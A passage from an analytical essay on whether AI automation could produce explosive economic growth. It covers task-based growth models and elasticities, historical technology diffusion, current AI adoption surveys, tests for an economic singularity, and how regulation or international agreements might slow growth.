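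The projections include a research sector in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce better machines. In the first of two scenarios, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had never sped up. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

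Newer figures are somewhat higher. In Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast scenario starts at 4.7% and rises to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. A later draft of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti's work.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. Even a long period of modest growth would therefore be little evidence about what would follow full automation.

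### Why the models disagree

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the dispute mainly to how strongly weak links limit output. The elasticity measures this. For any value below one, if machines become infinitely productive at all but a share s of tasks and nobody changes jobs, output can rise to at most

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level, where σ is the elasticity between tasks.

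| Share of tasks still at human speed | σ = 0.2 (later Jones–Tonetti draft) | σ = 0.3 (March draft) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 35 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,200 |

With 1% of tasks left to automate, the highest possible output is about 370 times larger at GATE's elasticity than at the lowest one. If automation stops short of the last tasks, the elasticity matters more than any other number in these models.

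Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to two examples. Software is about 2% of GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5 and by about 1% if it were 0.3. Mental work that AI might do earns about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. The 19% figure assumes that displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the workforce there, the gain would be about 48%.

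Evidence on the elasticity is mostly indirect. Studies that Jones and Tonetti cite estimate how easily capital replaces labour, with results of about 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates partly reflect machines taking over new tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Computing's share of US business income also suggests a low elasticity. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, it fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

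Other estimates are higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and notes that studies comparing occupations have found values both below and above one. Past data may also understate how far production could be redesigned to avoid a scarce task, because firms never had such a strong reason to try. Economists are too uncertain about the value to rule out either 0.3 or 0.6.

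The pace of automation also separates the models. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback from automation to research with a single number, which is roughly

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth rate

If this ratio is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. In the slow scenario, it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to GATE's 0.61, with the other inputs fixed, would increase it to about 1.6. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to the computer industry's 4% would increase it to about 2.1, even with the elasticity at 0.3. Similarly, Potlogea and Ho found that making the elasticity much lower in GATE usually failed to prevent large accelerations.

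The elasticity therefore determines how fast output can grow while people still do some of the work, and the pace of automation determines how long that stage lasts. Korinek and colleagues model faster automation with a middling elasticity. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year. Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with the 2.5% projection. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which explore different assumptions.

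Once machines can do every task, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Cunningham argues that if human work is still a bottleneck, full automation has not happened yet. If so, low projections from task models are mainly claims about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Bayesian Investor makes the same point and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots would match human workers around 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines reach that level in the 2040s or later. A shortage of energy or land could still limit growth after full automation, but the elasticities in these models don't measure how severe that limit would be.

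### Physical work as the likely remainder

The last human tasks will probably include a lot of physical work. AI researchers have long observed that mathematics is easier to automate than walking or handling objects, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used this idea to score 19,000 US work tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate. Maintenance, farming and construction were the least exposed to AI, while management and science were the most exposed. Because the scores are based on a theory about which tasks are hard to automate, they can't confirm that theory.

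Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely, which AI could therefore do without a robot. Jaime Sevilla, the group's director, thinks automating this work over a decade might raise growth to 10% a year, but that growth of 30% would require robots. The ceiling formula gives similar results. At GATE's elasticity, completely automating 30% of tasks over ten years would add about 6–9% a year, depending on how many workers changed jobs. At an elasticity of 0.3, it would add about 2–5%.

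Matthew Barnett's earlier article for Epoch AI, *Consequences of automating remote work*, found much larger effects. The economy doubled in the most conservative case and grew more than tenfold in an optimistic case that Barnett considered more likely. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* explains that Barnett had the AI model GPT-4o sort tasks, classed about 34% of them as remote, and assumed that AI could do roughly the same ones. The larger gains come mostly from assuming that remote work can easily replace other work. If displaced workers don't move to other jobs, the ceiling formula implies that automating 34% of tasks can double output only if the elasticity is at least 0.63, and can raise it tenfold only if the elasticity is at least 0.85. Past shifts between office and home are weak evidence for such values, because they never made remote work thousands of times more plentiful than physical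 work.

Physical work also limits research. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI speeds up only the mental part of research, while experiments still need people and equipment. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. They leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why their projections end in 2030.

How long people would keep doing physical work depends on how much more computing it takes than mental work. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025), an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work. If the world's computing capacity grows by about 22% a year, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If capacity kept doubling every ten months, as that of Nvidia's chips has, machines would take over physical work after 22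 years, and sooner still if the difference in computing were smaller. Bara also assumes an elasticity of one, so output keeps growing at half the pace of computing even while people do all the physical work. With an elasticity below one, growth would slow.

Edelman is less sure than Sevilla that physical work would hold growth back for long, because AI engineers could test a very large number of robot designs at once. In the meantime, AI could guide untrained people through skilled manual jobs by watching through a phone camera and showing them what to do next. Sevilla thinks such guidance might raise robot production by half but not much more, because factories would still have the same machines.

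Growth also depends on which physical tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and comforting a patient with dementia. Their formula treats each task as necessary for all output, but a robot factory that needs wiring doesn't need a kindergarten, at least once robots have replaced its staff. If the remaining work were mostly care and entertainment, industries that build machines could keep doubling, and measured growth would depend on how much people spent on human services. If the remaining work were in mines, power stations or chip plants, it would directly slow machine production. Bayesian Investor expects the first case, but task models that combine all work in one formula do not separate the two cases.

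### The trouble with counting tasks

All these models assume that work divides into separate tasks that machines can take over one at a time. Trammell doubts that it does. The first modern task model appeared in 1998, just after the US government published a large database of what each occupation involves, and Trammell suspects that different data would have led economists to a different model.

Counting the tasks that AI can do can overstate the gain in productivity, as in an example that Trammell heard from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. Suppose that Mishkin has to explain an idea to a colleague by email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI could write the email faster, but Mishkin would then have to study its wording before the call, which would take her longer than writing the email herself. She should therefore do both tasks without the AI. Someone counting tasks would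 consider half of the work automated and predict a large gain in productivity, but the actual gain would be zero.

If such links between tasks are common, task models could be wrong in three ways. The effects of AI could come later than the models show, because AI must be able to do a whole group of linked tasks before it is useful for any of them. The effects could then arrive more suddenly. They could also be larger, because one person can handle only so many related tasks, while a large AI system could keep track of an entire company's work at once and use what it learned from one task in thousands of others.

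In the interview, Ho suggested finer categories might solve the problem. Trammell replied that no single level of detail would work for every purpose. For example, some emails lead to a call and some don't, so AI could take over the same task in one case and be useless in the other. Trammell prefers measures that follow AI's progress directly, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks.

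The criticism applies to both models. GATE's result of 20% growth at 30% automation is doubtful if automating the first 30% of tasks brings little benefit until AI can also do the tasks linked to them. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario assumes that machines will keep taking over tasks gradually, as they have since 1950. If AI became able to do whole jobs at once, growth that had been steady for several decades could speed up with very little warning in the data.

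## How quickly technologies spread: past technologies and AI so far

In most task models, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a worker. Real firms take longer because managers have to hear about the machine, trust it, buy it and rearrange other work around it. If machines became able to do everything next year, this diffusion lag would spread the gain over many years, and growth would peak at a lower rate.

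### How slow adoption lowers the peak

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. A few firms start, many follow within a short time, and the last ones take much longer. A common formula for this is the logistic curve,

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt))

where S is the fraction of the eventual gain that has arrived, t is the number of years since the halfway point, and k sets the speed. S rises fastest at the halfway point, by k/4 a year. Getting from 10% to 90% takes T years, where T = 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k.

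Suppose that automation eventually multiplies output by M and that the logarithm of output follows this curve. The growth that automation adds is then ln M times the yearly rise in S, so at its highest it is

peak added growth = ln M × k/4 ≈ 1.1 × ln M / T

| Years from 10% to 90% (T) | Output triples (M = 3) | Output rises tenfold (M = 10) | Output rises a hundredfold (M = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
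| 5 | 24% | 51% | 101% |
| 10 | 12% | 25% | 51% |
| 20 | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| 30 | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These rates compound continuously and are in addition to whatever growth would have happened anyway. M is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much full automation would multiply output. But the peak rises only with the logarithm of M, so raising M from 10 to 100 doubles it. Cutting T from 30 years to 10 triples it.

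The result also depends on whether output or its logarithm follows the S-curve. If output does, the peak for M = 10 is 23% instead of 25% when T is 10, and still 8% when T is 30. Added growth then can't exceed 4.4/T, however large M is. That limit is 44% a year if T is 10 and 15% if T is 30.

Both versions treat automation as a one-time gain. If machines could keep building more machines after every firm had adopted them, slow adoption would delay fast growth but might not lower the peak growth rate. The formula is most useful if something else, such as scarce land or consumers' tastes, stops the expansion once output has multiplied by M.

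Countries also start at different times. This lowers peak world growth, but the effect is limited because early adopters soon make up more of the world economy. If a country with a quarter of world output went through a tenfold rise with a T of 10, and no other country automated anything, world growth would still rise by about 14 percentage points at its peak.

### Electric motors and computers

The best-known study of a technology that spread slowly is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison's companies opened their first central power stations in 1882, in London and New York. By 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached 50% roughly two decades later. On a logistic curve, going from 5% to 50% in 20 years means a T of about 30 years.

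Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then be single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the others. But this usually required building a new factory while the old one still worked.

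Productivity rose late and then quickly. In US manufacturing, TFP growth was about 5 percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the decade before, and David found that the growth of electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of this. That half, about 2.5 percentage points a year, adds up to about 28% over ten years. Electrification therefore had a small M as well as a long T, so its modest effect on overall growth doesn't show that slow adoption alone would keep growth low after full automation.

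Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. For most of the technologies, no record shows when a country first used them, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the curve of later use, which rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steamships and motorships but less than 20 years for personal computers, and newer technologies generally arrived faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

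These 45 years measure how long a technology took to reach a country, so they are not an estimate of T, which is how long a technology takes to spread once it is there. They are more useful for judging when poorer countries would join an acceleration than how high growth would peak in the first country to automate.

Even after firms have started to reorganise, official statistics can hide the benefits for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning procedures and training colleagues to use a new technology. Measured output falls to 90, because statisticians don't count better procedures as output. The next year, the ten return to their usual work and the company produces 120 units. Measured productivity has fallen by 10% and then risen by a third,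 although the real improvement was 20%.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used companies' stock market values to estimate how much of this uncounted investment had accompanied spending on computers and software. Counting it put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure. The J-curve could make measured growth after automation look disappointing at first, and could later make its peak higher than the true one.

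### How many businesses and people use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten because they measure different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of them. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of its US business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes this figure as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a representative sample.

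The US Census Bureau does use a representative sample. Every two weeks it asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the survey. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports about a quarter in December, and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. Businesses seem to be adopting AI slightly faster than they expected. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, 20% to 23% said they would be using AI within six months.

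Large companies are much more likely to use AI than small ones. According to figures up to early October compiled by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, about 41% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50. The share of companies that use AI therefore understates the share of people who work for one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

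The Census figures also give a rough estimate of T. If every business eventually uses AI, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in about 11 months fits a logistic curve with a T of about nine years. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked a narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which also implies a T of about nine years. The series may now become harder to interpret because the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI since 19 October 2026, as a result of an executive order.

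A T of nine years is less than a third of the figure for factory electrification, but the two measure different things. David's figures give the share of factory power that came from electric motors. The Census Bureau counts a business as using AI if one employee has used it once in two weeks. A similar measure for electricity would have counted every factory with at least one electric motor.

Individuals have taken up AI even faster. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a figure of 1.2 billion by September 2026, or about one in seven people in the world. These people already owned the phones and computers they needed, but robots could not spread this way because each one would have to be built.

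### Trying a tool and reorganising around it

Most people who use AI at work don't use it much. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

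That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1899. The comparison is loose because hours of human use are a poor measure of how much work AI does. Someone can spend a minute giving instructions to an AI agent that then works for hours. If agents did most of a company's work, its executives might spend very little time using AI.

The reported effects on businesses are small too. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three, or less than 0.5% a year. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses about employment between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% said AI had made no difference. About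 18% of businesses were using AI at the time, so at most about a quarter of those had seen it change their number of employees.

AI has affected profits more often, but it is hard to tell by how much. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had raised operating profit, roughly the same share as a year earlier. The question doesn't distinguish small effects from large ones, and respondents could only guess what profits would have been without AI.

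Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the productivity statistics will not show an AI boom until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. This fits the history of electric motors. But we would also expect weak results if current AI systems could not yet do enough linked tasks to replace whole jobs. The data do not show whether the cause is slow reorganisation or limited ability, and only slow reorganisation would still hold growth back once machines could do everything.

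### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually. They argue that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because mistakes would be dangerous. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they cautioned that readers who had come to favor the idea after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model might have misunderstood it.

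Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a time of faster progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients.

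In effect, they see such delays, and therefore T, as something that societies can partly choose. They criticise people who stop the analysis once they have found a bottleneck, and ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulations. They also object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

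How well the argument applies to full automation depends on where people are still involved. A hospital that gives its doctors AI tools has to retrain the doctors, change their schedules and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A laboratory run entirely by machines wouldn't need to retrain anybody, but to test a new drug it would still have to find patients who agree to take part and wait for their bodies to respond. Full automation would remove many of the organisational delays that slowed the adoption of past technologies, but not delays that come from customers, biology or the law.

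This also limits what we can learn from electrification. Factory owners in 1900 had to work out by trial and error how to arrange a factory around electric motors, and few engineers had ever done it. Machines that could do all work could also do the work of those engineers and their managers. Past lags included the time people needed to learn, which might be much shorter in a fully automated economy.

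### The case that automation need not wait for old firms

In a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman gave several reasons AI could spread unusually fast. Sevilla said a firm without the software to connect AI to its work could ask the AI to write it. Edelman added that an AI company could look through what its users had been doing, find tasks its latest model could now handle, and send those users a link. New abilities would often arrive as an update to a product people already had. Edelman expected people to learn about a new ability within a year or two of its release, and possibly within months.

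Sevilla was more cautious and expected many people to want a human to check what AI produced, especially where security mattered. Edelman replied that such checks would soon become a formality. The reviewer would ask the AI whether the work was good and approve it, and customers could not tell the difference. Then somebody would offer nearly the same service without the reviewer at a much lower price. Investors could also buy a company whose employees were already letting AI do their jobs, and dismiss most of them.

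New firms could therefore automate the economy even if old ones never changed. Suppose that fully automated firms start with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while all other firms grow by 2% and never adapt. If customers treat their products as equivalent and prices stay the same, growth of the whole economy looks like this:

| Years since the start | Automated firms' share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy |
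|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 19 | 50% | 16% |
| 30 | 94% | 28% |

The automated firms' share of the economy follows an S-curve with a T of 18 years, the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90%. If these firms started with 10% of the economy, they would reach half of it in about nine years. The lag here depends on how fast they can expand, not on how long managers at other firms take to change their minds.

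Fast growth would also make old buildings and equipment, which did so much to delay the spread of electric motors, less of an obstacle, because they would soon be a small share of all capital even if they were never converted. If capital grows by 3% a year and 5% of it wears out each year, new capital takes about nine years to make up half of the total. If capital grows by 30% a year and wears out at the same rate, that takes just over two years.

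There is a little evidence that new firms adopt AI faster. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms, although these firms still had human workers. The main weakness of the argument is that a software company can double its number of AI workers by renting more chips, but an automated builder or hospital also needs robots, premises and customers who trust it. Growth of 30% a year for 30 years would multiply the automated firms' output about 2,600 times. Few companies in any physical industry have grown nearly that much.

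For T to be ten years or less, automation would probably have to spread mostly through new firms, or through old ones that let AI reorganise them. A T of 30 years would be more plausible if people still had to approve each change, or if robots remained scarce. These judgements rest on reasoning about mechanisms rather than on measurements, because no economy has yet had machines that could replace its workers.

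### Looking for signs of an acceleration

If a large acceleration in growth were approaching, economic statistics should eventually show it. The economist William Nordhaus devised a set of tests for this in the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), where "singularity" means growth above 20% a year. In the underlying model, growth explodes only if information can easily replace other things.

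| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No acceleration | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Rising, but would reach 80% only around 2100 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a faster and faster rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.4% in 1960–90 to 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
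| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slightly | Negative |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | Rising, but more than a century away from dominating | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Slowed from 1.8% a year in 1960–90 to 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

Nordhaus used 80% as the threshold for capital's share because growth began to accelerate at about that point in a numerical example. Five of the seven tests were negative, and the two positive ones implied a date about a hundred years away, so Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Some of the tests are debatable. For example, wage growth should speed up only while workers remain useful, and in some models of full automation wages collapse.

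Trammell later updated the tests and added some similar indicators. In the 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he reported that they were all as flat as when Nordhaus first measured them, but that is no longer quite true. Trammell now works with Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy on a regularly updated version, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. In July 2026 the team rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The growth of output, TFP and output per hour of work were all neutral, and the team saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

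The two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of business capital that consists of software and research, are less striking than they sound. To rate an indicator, the team fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator counts as strong evidence if it is now higher than in 95% of the simulations. One that has kept rising at its old pace can pass this test, and the team describes both indicators as continuing their historical trends. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, quotes the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

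Still, six of the 12 indicators are in the mild or strong categories, compared with the two or three or so that would be there by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. The indicators often move together, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from 12 independent tests.

The team dropped one of Nordhaus's tests, the ratio of capital to output, because automation could raise or lower it. Companies might build up a lot of capital before automation raises output much, which would increase the ratio. But once machines could run without workers, each would produce more and the ratio would fall.

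### Why the warning could come late

Trammell compares these tests to a weather forecaster who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining, because they measure effects that have already reached the economy. If AI first improved enormously inside a few laboratories and only then began to change other industries, most of the indicators would stay flat until shortly before growth took off.

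Because adoption follows an S-curve, the tests give the least warning of the fastest accelerations. With M = 10 and T = 10, growth peaks at 25 percentage points above normal, but automation adds only about 1.2 points ten years before the peak. An ordinary boom could add as much, and the early part of a J-curve could cancel it out in the statistics. With T = 30, automation already adds about 5 points ten years before the peak, which would be hard to miss.

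Some indicators, such as real interest rates, could move sooner. Real rates should rise as soon as people expect to be much richer. The Stanford team rates them as mild evidence because they are high but not far outside their historical range. This suggests that investors don't expect explosive growth within the next decade, though they could be wrong.

Another possible early sign is what Trammell calls the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of a product's price that ultimately pays for capital rather than labour once all its suppliers are counted. When a customer pays $5 for a cup of coffee, some of the money goes to the barista, some to the owners of the café, and the rest to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity, who in turn pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. If the network-adjusted capital share of some product reached 100%, machines could go on making it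 without any human help.

Computer chips are especially important to track, because automating their production could drive automation elsewhere. Trammell found that capital and labour each accounted for about half of the cost of chips, and that these shares had hardly changed. But sufficiently detailed US data come out only once every five years, so a fast change could be well under way before the data showed it. Trammell also acknowledges looking only at the United States, although other countries, such as Japan, have automated some industries further. Many economists in eighteenth-century France made a similar mistake. They believed that all real wealth came from the land and wanted workers to return to the countryside, when industrialisation was already starting in Britain.

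## Regulation and international agreements: could they hold growth down for decades?

Most growth models leave governments out. Trammell, for example, asked about growth with AI that is "fully aligned and minimally regulated". But a law can restrict the use of machines long after they become cheaper than people, and it binds the new firms that might otherwise spread automation quickly.

Governments could restrict the development of AI, restrict its use, or agree to cap growth for safety or stability. Restrictions on development matter most before full automation, because they can delay it. After that, a ban on training better machines would slow later progress, but existing machines could still build factories and more machines. Growth would then depend mainly on what the law allowed machines to do and firms to build.

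### Erdil and Besiroglu's assessment

Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain work (such as treating patients without human supervision), or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Training a leading AI model takes so much hardware that limits on the largest runs should be enforceable for some time. A large, visible failure might also frighten governments into acting.

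Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth. Rules could prevent a tenfold acceleration, but generally only if countries around the world kept them in place for decades, and each country would be tempted to drop them for the wealth and military power AI could bring. They therefore expect AI rules to work more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped weapons from spreading, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

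Even an agreement as effective as the most successful arms control would not hold down world growth. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than 50 years after the non-proliferation treaty took effect. But if nine large economies automated fully, world growth would still rise sharply, even if every other country abstained.

Limits on training also get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Besiroglu put the fall in cost at about 60% a year in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, and governments would have to watch a huge number of small developers instead of a few large companies.

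### Reserving work for people

Clancy points out that new drugs already need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers, accountants and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects governments to adapt such rules to AI eventually, but slowly. No single rule would prevent explosive growth, in Clancy's view, but many rules combined with other obstacles might.

The ceiling formula from task models gives an idea of how much work such rules would have to cover. Suppose the economy would grow by 3% a year without further automation. Growing by 5% a year instead would make it 78% larger after 30 years. To keep average growth below 5% over those 30 years, the law would therefore have to reserve enough essential tasks for people that infinitely productive machines in all other tasks could raise output by no more than 78%.

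| Elasticity between tasks | Share of tasks to reserve if displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere | Share to reserve if they all move to the reserved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 75% |
| 0.61 | 69% | 80% |

Preventing explosive growth would take less. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, suggests that reserving 25% of tasks for people might be enough if other work depended heavily on those tasks. Today's licences reserve a smaller share, since a little over a fifth of employed Americans hold one and an unlicensed assistant could do many of the tasks in their jobs.

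Laws that protect lawyers and hairdressers also would not stop robots from building solar panels. Clancy replies that the sectors best protected by interest groups could come to make up a large share of the economy. A law that requires a human doctor would then slow measured growth, just as patients who insist on one would.

Liability can have a similar effect without banning anything. A company that must pay for a machine's mistakes may keep a person to check the machine's work. If checking takes a tenth as long as the task used to take, output per person can rise at most tenfold.

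Small protections can last for decades. Oregon banned self-service petrol pumps in 1951 and kept the ban in parts of the state until 2023, presumably because it cost each driver very little. Reserving half of all work for people would cost far more, and the workers it protected might be too weak politically to defend it. Besiroglu argued that people whose labour had lost its value could lose political influence, especially if AI could suppress protests, and that those who profited from AI would then shape the rules. Clancy replied that this assumes AI is already extremely powerful. If many small obstacles kept AI less powerful, workers would keep their influence and the rules might survive.

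### Permits for power and building

Machines need electricity and somewhere to work, so permits could slow growth even if the law allowed machines to do any job. Suppose that all new capital has to wait D years for approval and construction. The capital that comes into use today then reflects what people invested D years ago, when the economy was smaller, and the formula for growth from saving becomes

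growth = s × (Y/K) × e^(−D × growth) − d

The table uses one of the earlier examples with faster growth, in which people save half of output, yearly output is two-thirds of the capital stock, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Wait before new capital comes into use | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 5 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 9% |
| 25 years | 5% |

Full environmental reviews of large US federal projects took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s. If everything had to wait that long, growth in this example would fall by more than half, but it would still be about four times today's rate. The real effect would probably be smaller, because robots and computers do not need planning permission. Refusing permits would slow growth more than delaying them. A government that approved no more power stations would limit output much as a shortage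 of land would.

### What a country gains by breaking ranks

A country that limits its growth falls behind one that does not, and a large economic lead could easily become a military one. If one country grows by 20% a year and the other by 3%, the ratio of the faster-growing economy to the slower one rises by a factor of (1.20/1.03)^20, or about 21, over 20 years. If the faster-growing economy began at a tenth of the other's size, it would overtake it after about 15 years.

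A single country that broke a worldwide cap could also undo it. Suppose that a country with 1% of world output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. World growth passes 5% after about nine years, when the country's share of output reaches 7%. If the country started with only 0.1% of world output, world growth would take about 19 years to pass 5%.

A small country would have to import most of its chips and machines at first, so other countries could try to cut off its supplies. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that England tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England repealed the bans once they looked futile.

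Despite the temptation to defect, two rival countries might both most want to hold back, as long as neither has to do so alone and fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies are in the same position. An agreement could let rivals hold back together, but only if each could tell whether the others were keeping to it.

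### Technologies that governments held back

Besiroglu acknowledged that regulation has arguably slowed several technologies, including nuclear energy and human genetic manipulation, but doubted that much can be learned about AI from these examples, because AI is worth so much more. Four cases allow a rough test of that argument.

**Nuclear power.** Nuclear plants' share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%. American utilities started no new reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. The two they have built since, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Regulation was only part of the reason for nuclear power's decline. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly, and gas became cheap.

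Other countries expanded nuclear power. France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from under 10% in the early 1970s to about 75% by 1990, and China went from three reactors in 2000 to more than 55. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so even if more nuclear power had halved electricity prices, the direct saving would have been about 1% of GDP.

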